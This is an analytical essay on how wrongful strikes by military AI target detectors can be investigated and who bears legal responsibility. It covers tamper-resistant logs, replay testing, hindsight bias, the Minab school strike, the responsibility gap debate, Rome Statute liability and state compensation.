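If the army kept the right records, a review after an attack can establish what the truck detector did and what the people using it saw. It can seldom establish why the detector did it, and it cannot give anyone foresight they lacked before the strike. Suppose the detector marks a truck near the checkpoint with a score of 0.93. An operator approves the mark after 11 seconds, the commander orders a strike, and the truck turns out to have been carrying timber.

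### The records investigators need

| Record | What it can help to establish |
|---|---|
| Sensor input: the original video, with time, position and camera settings | What the detector had to work with |
| Model version, threshold and other settings | Which program to test, and whether anyone changed it after the legal review |
| Every mark and score, including those for vehicles nobody attacked | Whether this mistake was rare or common |
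| What the operator's screen showed | Whether the operator had the score, a clear picture or a warning |
| The time taken and each step, such as zooming in or opening another source | How much checking the approval involved |
| The commander's other information: test reports, intelligence, warnings, limits on use | What a reasonable commander could have expected |

The last row matters most for foreseeability and is the one software is least likely to record by itself. For example, a commander may have heard about the timber lorries in conversation with a colleague.

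Khachatryan, in *Military AI Challenges Human Accountability*, asks armies to keep tamper-resistant records of every input and decision. He also wants them to record which options people considered and rejected, and who was responsible at each stage, from collecting the training data to using the system. One way to make records tamper-resistant is to give each entry a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even a single pixel. Each entry includes the previous entry's hash, and the unit regularly sends the latest hash to an outside body. Anyone who later rewrote an entry would have to change every hash after it, and the outside copy would no longer match. The method protects only what the software recorded.

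A loitering munition destroys its memory when it detonates. It can transmit its last images before impact, but a one-megabyte picture takes eight seconds to send over a link that carries one megabit a second, and the enemy may be jamming the link. Armies that want to review such strikes have to plan for this before they buy the weapon.

### Replaying the video

Investigators can load the archived model, use the same settings, and feed it the video it received. If the lorry scores 0.93 again, they have good evidence that this version of the detector marks this lorry in these images. They can then rule out some other explanations, such as a fault in the display or an operator who clicked on the wrong vehicle. If the lorry scores only 0.40, the replay differs from the original run in some way. The archive may hold the wrong version of the model, or the video may have lost detail when it was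 compressed for storage.

Small differences between the two runs are normal because computer chips round numbers differently. They hardly matter for a score of 0.93, but with a threshold of 0.8, the operator sees a box at 0.8001 and no box at 0.7999.

Replay is much weaker evidence of why the detector marked a target, because it can disprove a stated reason more easily than it can confirm one. Suppose the maker says that the detector mistook the lorry's canvas cover for an army one. Investigators edit the cover out of the video, and the score falls to 0.60. They then restore the cover and edit out the checkpoint, and the score falls to 0.55. Removing either one alone would have stopped the detector from marking the lorry, so the maker's statement is true but incomplete. The maker has a commercial reason to prefer it, because mistaking a canvas cover sounds more understandable than being influenced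 by a checkpoint. If the score had stayed at 0.92 without the cover, the investigators could have rejected the maker's reason, provided that their editing changed nothing else.

An agent built on a language model can give different answers to the same input. If it recommended the lorry in a target file, investigators can run it 100 times on the same reports. If it recommends the lorry 97 times, it makes this mistake regularly, and if it does so three times, the officer happened to receive a rare mistake. The reasoning the agent wrote down at the time can suggest why it recommended the lorry, but still doesn't establish it.

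A replay cannot show what people thought. The operator may say he approved the mark because of an intercepted radio message. His account is probably wrong if the log shows that he never opened the message, but a record that he opened it doesn't show that it persuaded him.

### Foresight and hindsight

After the strike, investigators collect pictures of 200 green timber lorries near checkpoints and find that the detector marks 180 of them. The mistake looks inevitable in hindsight, but in the test report the commander read, the detector had marked none of 3,000 civilian vehicles, and nobody had noticed that the test included no timber lorries. The new results show that the fault existed before the strike. Since the law judges commanders on the information reasonably available beforehand, investigators must also find out who could have discovered the fault and when. An operator's complaint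 from the week before would be better evidence of this than further tests of the detector.

People find it hard to ignore what they learned after an event when they judge how likely it was. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of historical events and told some of them how the events had ended. They rated that ending as more likely than people who had not been told it, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it.

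An army could reduce this bias by giving ten experienced officers the files for 20 attacks, including the one on the timber lorry, and asking which they would have approved. The files would leave out the results of every attack. If eight officers approve the strike on the lorry, that is some evidence that a reasonable commander might have done so. It is not conclusive, because all ten may have learned to trust the detector too much.

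Investigators can also learn little about the detector's error rate from a single mistake. Suppose 500 drones each meet ten civilian vehicles in a day, and the wrongful-strike rate is 0.1%, the highest that is plausible after 3,000 error-free trials. The tests would then be consistent with about five wrongful strikes a day but not with fifteen or more, which would happen by chance on fewer than one day in 4,000 if the mistakes were independent. Investigators can make this comparison only if they have records of the vehicles that the drones left alone.

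A review is most useful for the next attack. Once investigators have reported the timber lorry problem, a commander who sends the same detector down the sawmill road can no longer call such a mistake unforeseeable. If the fault causes five wrongful strikes a day, 70 more will occur during a two-week review. A one-line warning on the first evening, "do not rely on marks on timber lorries", could prevent most of them, and the full explanation can follow.

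Something similar may have happened after the strike on the school in Minab. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the tools Palantir added to Maven afterwards have found some anomalies in other intelligence. Planners now have a specific reason to recheck the intelligence on the affected sites, and a general reason to check how old any other target's entry is.

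Armies have an incentive not to review their attacks, because each finding makes future mistakes harder to excuse. But ignorance is a poor defence, because a commander who refuses to read incident reports is in much the same position as one who does not read the test report.

### Must a state investigate?

Under article 87 of Additional Protocol I, states must require commanders to prevent, suppress and report breaches of the law, and to start disciplinary or criminal proceedings where appropriate. The ICRC's study of customary law adds that states must investigate war crimes their forces allegedly committed and, if appropriate, prosecute the suspects. Human Rights Watch's *Middle East conflict attacks on civilians and harms to children must end* (March 2026) called on the United States to investigate the Minab strike as a war crime.

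These duties to investigate apply to suspected breaches, not to every civilian death. This causes difficulty with opaque systems because most war crimes require some degree of intent or knowledge. An officer who blames the software for a mistaken strike may suspect nobody and see no reason to investigate, although only an investigation could reveal that someone had ignored a warning.

The war in Yemen shows how useful the label "technical error" can be. UN experts were concerned about how often the Saudi-led coalition's investigators used it to explain civilian losses, without any apparent change in the coalition's procedures afterwards. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, cites this as a warning against treating every failure of military AI as a technical error, since lawyers traditionally do not regard harm from such errors as a breach.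 A broken tail fin is a technical error, but the truck detector was working as trained when it marked the timber lorry. If its tests had shown a false-positive rate of 1%, such mistakes were part of its normal performance.

### Why reviews fail

Updating the detector after the strike can destroy evidence. Engineers will rightly want to retrain it on timber lorries as soon as possible. But if investigators replay the video on the new version, the lorry may score 0.20, and they may wrongly conclude that the detector could not have marked it. Keeping a copy of every version easily solves this for a model that does not learn during use. If the model does learn during use, the software has to save its parameters at each engagement. *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) warns prosecutors that they may struggle to reconstruct how a system worked at the time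 of the attack if it has changed since.

Lewis (2022), in *On ‘Responsible AI’ in War*, describes a "double black box", in which military secrecy surrounds technology that is already opaque. Ashley Deeks, an American law professor, used the phrase as the title of a 2025 book. Even an army's own engineers may be unable to explain why the detector marked the lorry, and outsiders may have no way to learn that a detector was involved. According to Lewis, armed forces mostly just repeat general assurances that their people obey the law.

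Armies have some good reasons for secrecy. If investigators published the finding about canvas covers and checkpoints, the enemy could park buses beside checkpoints. But this is a reason to limit who sees the finding, not to block the investigation. Inspectors with security clearance could replay the video and publish only whether the army had known about the fault.

Makers can also obstruct a review. Khachatryan notes that trade secret protection can prevent independent examination. But investigators can replay the video without the model's parameters by sending 1,000 images to the maker's sealed software and reading the scores. They need to test it independently because a maker that denies its product was at fault, as Palantir did after Minab, could lose contracts or face lawsuits if it were. The denial may still be right, especially if the error was already in the customer's data.

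Often nobody reaches the site. If the lorry burns on a road behind enemy lines, the army's damage assessment may count it as a destroyed military truck, and no review will begin unless a relative, journalist or aid worker reports the death. Lewis points out that outsiders must be able to discover that an AI system was used and attribute its use to a state before they can judge whether that use was lawful.

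The Minab case shows what outsiders can establish and the limits of their findings. According to Zee News, the Trump administration first tried to blame Iranian forces, but weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, an American missile that Iran does not have. The Hindustan Times, citing Bloomberg, reports that some Pentagon staff had known within hours that the United States was responsible. Outsiders also had satellite pictures of the school. A UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires.

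Outsiders could not see the staff work before the strike. The Pentagon's inquiry reportedly found that nobody from the teams that work to reduce civilian harm, which had suffered staff cuts, had reviewed the site beforehand. Replaying Maven would not reveal this. Investigators have to interview people and read duty rosters, and only the Pentagon can compel the interviews and the release of the rosters.

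In July, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that Congress was pressing for the findings to be published. In October, The Straits Times cited sources who said that officials meant to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest. A provision in the House's defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it, but the 30 days would not begin while the Pentagon calls the investigation ongoing.

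### Is there a responsibility gap?

Even if a review overcomes these difficulties and finds that the detector made an unexpected mistake, some philosophers and lawyers would argue that nobody is responsible for it. Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for machines that learn, because their makers cannot fully predict their later behaviour. Robert Sparrow applied the idea to autonomous weapons in 2007. He argued that it would be unfair to blame programmers for behaviour they could not control and had warned about, or commanders for targets they did not choose. He also argued that punishing a machine is pointless.

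Pacholska replies that the argument overlooks states. Under the general law of state responsibility, a state is responsible if an act is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. Soldiers are organs of the state, so their acts count as the state's even when they exceed their orders. Nobody has to prove that an individual intended the harm, unless the obligation itself requires intent. When the drone hits the timber lorry, the relevant act is the commander's decision to launch it, which is attributable to the state even if the software chose the target and the detector is opaque.

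There must still be a breach, and Pacholska locates the real gap here. In her example, a sensor system at an army base flags a group of people approaching at night. They are villagers fleeing an armed group, carrying machetes for protection, and they do not respond to lights and audio warnings. In one version, the commander asks human sentries for confirmation, they also judge the group hostile, and he orders an attack. She thinks that if he could not feasibly have done more, his mistake was honest and reasonable and he did not break the law. Without a breach, his state is not responsible either. It makes no legal difference whether the mistake began with the software or the sentries.

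Lawyers disagree about whether a state breaks the rule against attacking civilians when its forces attack them by mistake. Some hold that the rule is objective, so the state breaks it however reasonable the mistake. There is little case law for the opposing view, that the rule prohibits only intentional attacks. In 2005 the commission that settled claims from the 1998–2000 war between Eritrea and Ethiopia declined to hold Eritrea responsible for some shelling damage, partly because the evidence did not suggest an intention to target civilians. In 2017 the English High Court described the rule as one against intentional attacks, but Pacholska acknowledges that the remark was arguably not essential to its decision. She also finds support for the opposing view in the official positions of Israel, New Zealand and the United States.

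In her other version, the system fires at the villagers without anyone's approval. Pacholska considers this clearly unlawful, because the army did not do everything feasible to verify the target, and she holds the state responsible. Her conclusion is sound for a weapon that fires at people without any check, but it does not automatically apply to a drone that attacks vehicles within tight limits, because its commander may have taken every feasible precaution before launch.

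She also proposes that lawyers could treat future weapons that can rewrite their own rules of operation as agents of the state and attribute their conduct to the state directly, since it might be unfair to discipline a commander for such a weapon's mistake. No court has tried this, and it would not close the gap she identifies. If attacking civilians breaks the rule only when the attacker means to do so or makes an unreasonable mistake, a court would have to ask what the weapon intended, and a weapon has no intentions.

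### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

Criminal responsibility falls on individuals and requires a guilty state of mind. The main permanent court for war crimes, the International Criminal Court (ICC), applies a 1998 treaty called the Rome Statute. Neither the United States nor Iran is a member of the court. The Statute requires intent and knowledge unless its definition of a crime sets a different standard. It defines knowledge as awareness of a fact, or awareness that a result "will occur in the ordinary course of events". A mistake of fact is a defence if it means the accused lacked the required state of mind, and the Statute does not expressly require the mistake to be reasonable.

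If the timber lorry's driver dies, the obvious charge is intentionally directing an attack against civilians, but it would fail if the commander genuinely believed the lorry was an army truck. Scharf and Bazzy ask whether relying on the faulty output was a reasonable mistake of fact, which is the right question for humanitarian law. Before the ICC, even an unreasonable belief could prevent a conviction if it was genuine, although judges may well doubt that the commander really held an absurd belief.

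Article 8(2)(b)(iv), which deals with harm to people near a lawful target, makes it a crime to intentionally launch an attack knowing that it "will cause" incidental harm "clearly excessive" in relation to the overall military advantage anticipated. This is much narrower than the rule of proportionality in Additional Protocol I, which applies to harm that "may be expected" and is "excessive". Under the court's Elements of Crimes, the accused must also have personally judged that the harm would be excessive, and judges assess this on the information the accused had at the time.

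Suppose an army truck stops at a market and a model estimates that two civilians are nearby when there are 40. A commander who relies on the estimate without looking may break the duty to take precautions, but does not know that the harm will be clearly excessive. If the log shows that the commander's screen displayed video of the crowded stalls for 90 seconds, the prosecution has a much better case that the commander knew. The record of the screen could matter more than any explanation of the model.

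| What the commander did | Breach of the duty of precautions | Recklessness, the minimum in the ICTY's Galić case | Knowledge, as the ICC usually requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read good tests, checked the video, and met a mistake nobody knew about | Probably not | No | No |
| Never opened the report that described the timber lorry problem | Yes | Perhaps, if the commander suspected what was in it | No |
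| Read it and sent the drone down the sawmill road anyway | Yes | Probably | Only if a wrongful strike was almost certain |
| Saw a school bus on the video and let the attack continue | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Learning systems cause the most trouble in the third row, because the risk there is real but less than certain. Large numbers complicate these cases further, because a general who orders 500 patrols, each with a 10% chance of hitting a civilian vehicle, can be practically certain that some of them will. A prosecutor could argue that the general was therefore aware that this would occur in the ordinary course of events. The defence would answer that the general directed the patrols at army trucks, and that any general who orders a long bombardment can be equally sure that some shells will kill civilians. On a charge of attacking civilians intentionally, the defence probably has the better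 argument. Its argument is much weaker under humanitarian law if somebody had offered the general a detector with a tenth of the error rate.

Scharf and Bazzy use the killing of Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander, as an example of how AI complicates accountability. According to press reports they cite, Israel used an experimental tool in late 2023 to estimate his location from intercepted calls. Israel then struck the area despite internal warnings that the attack would destroy several apartment buildings, and more than 125 civilians died. But the AI is not the main difficulty in this case, because it estimated where Biari was, while the warnings concerned the people around him. A prosecutor would ask what the officers who received those warnings expected, as in a case without AI.

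### Commanders and "digital subordinates"

Military commanders can also be criminally responsible for crimes their forces commit. Article 28 of the Rome Statute applies if they had effective control over the forces, knew or "should have known" about the crimes, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent them or to refer them for investigation and prosecution. "Should have known" is a lower standard than knowledge, so it could cover a commander who did not read the test report.

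Scharf and Bazzy want judges to treat targeting software as a "digital subordinate" under this rule. A commander has to train human subordinates, intervene to prevent violations, and punish offenders. For software, training would mean designing and testing it to comply with the law, and intervening would mean monitoring it and being able to stop it. Since punishing software makes no sense, punishment would fall on the people responsible for it. Scharf and Bazzy would also count developers, operators and procurement officers as commanders of a kind, because they all influence which targets the system recommends.

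The analogy fails at the first element of command responsibility, a crime by a subordinate, because software that lacks intent and knowledge cannot commit one. Scharf and Bazzy answer that courts could treat the system as an unindicted co-perpetrator. But under the Rome Statute, judges must construe crimes strictly and not extend them by analogy, and a defence lawyer would surely argue that the same principle applies here. A programmer who left the company a year ago also has no effective control over a drone in flight.

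Ordinary command responsibility already covers many cases without the analogy. Operators who knowingly approve strikes on civilians are human subordinates committing crimes. A general who should have known and did nothing may be responsible, even if software proposed every target. So may a general who learns of the crimes afterwards and suppresses the review.

### The people who built it

Engineers and managers may know more than anyone about a detector's faults. Suppose an engineer deletes 12 false marks from the test report before a sale. The commander who relies on the report is innocent, but the engineer may be guilty of fraud or manslaughter in a national court. A war crime is harder to prove because the Rome Statute requires someone who aids a crime to act "for the purpose of facilitating" it, and the engineer's purpose was to make a sale.

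Scharf and Bazzy look for another basis for liability in the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader. Prosecutors charged him as a principal in an attack on the village of Bogoro, but in 2014 the ICC convicted him as an accessory because he had helped to supply the weapons. Scharf and Bazzy argue by analogy that people who knowingly contribute to a risky targeting system could be accessories to the acts of a "digital co-perpetrator". This would cover programmers and procurement officers as well as commanders.

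The analogy leaves out that article 25(3)(d), the rule the judges applied, requires a group of people with a common criminal purpose, and that the judges found Katanga knew the militia intended the crimes. If an army honestly wants to hit only trucks, there is no such purpose for an engineer to know about. Scharf and Bazzy also say that accessory liability would remove the incentive to stay ignorant about a system's faults, but a rule that depends on knowledge leaves that incentive in place. They sometimes extend the rule to people who "should have known". That extension has the same weakness as an older doctrine, the extended form of joint criminal enterprise, which they had objected to partly because it rested on weak legal foundations and was absent from the Rome Statute.

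Rejecting strict liability, under which prosecutors would not have to prove fault, is easier to defend. Strict liability would probably require amending the Rome Statute, and it would let courts imprison people who had done nothing blameworthy. The wider claim of a responsibility gap is right about criminal law to the extent that no one will be criminally responsible for many wrongful strikes. This was already true of artillery and of the Patriot crews in 2003. Automation may make it more common by spreading a decision over more people, each of whom contributes a small and defensible part.

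A state can compensate victims without finding a culprit. States often make voluntary payments to the families of dead civilians without admitting responsibility, as the United States did after its 2015 strike on the hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. Rebecca Crootof proposed in 2016 that states should be liable for "war torts", serious violations for which they would owe compensation whether or not anyone committed them wilfully. Space law goes further, making a state that launches an object liable for damage it does on the ground, regardless of fault. In 1981 the Soviet Union paid Canada three million Canadian dollars after a nuclear-powered satellite broke up over northern Canada. States have not accepted a similar rule for weapons, and those that use many drones have an obvious reason to resist one. But an army that can estimate that 500 patrols will hit about 50 civilian vehicles can also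 estimate the cost of compensating the owners and their families, and set the money aside before the patrols begin.
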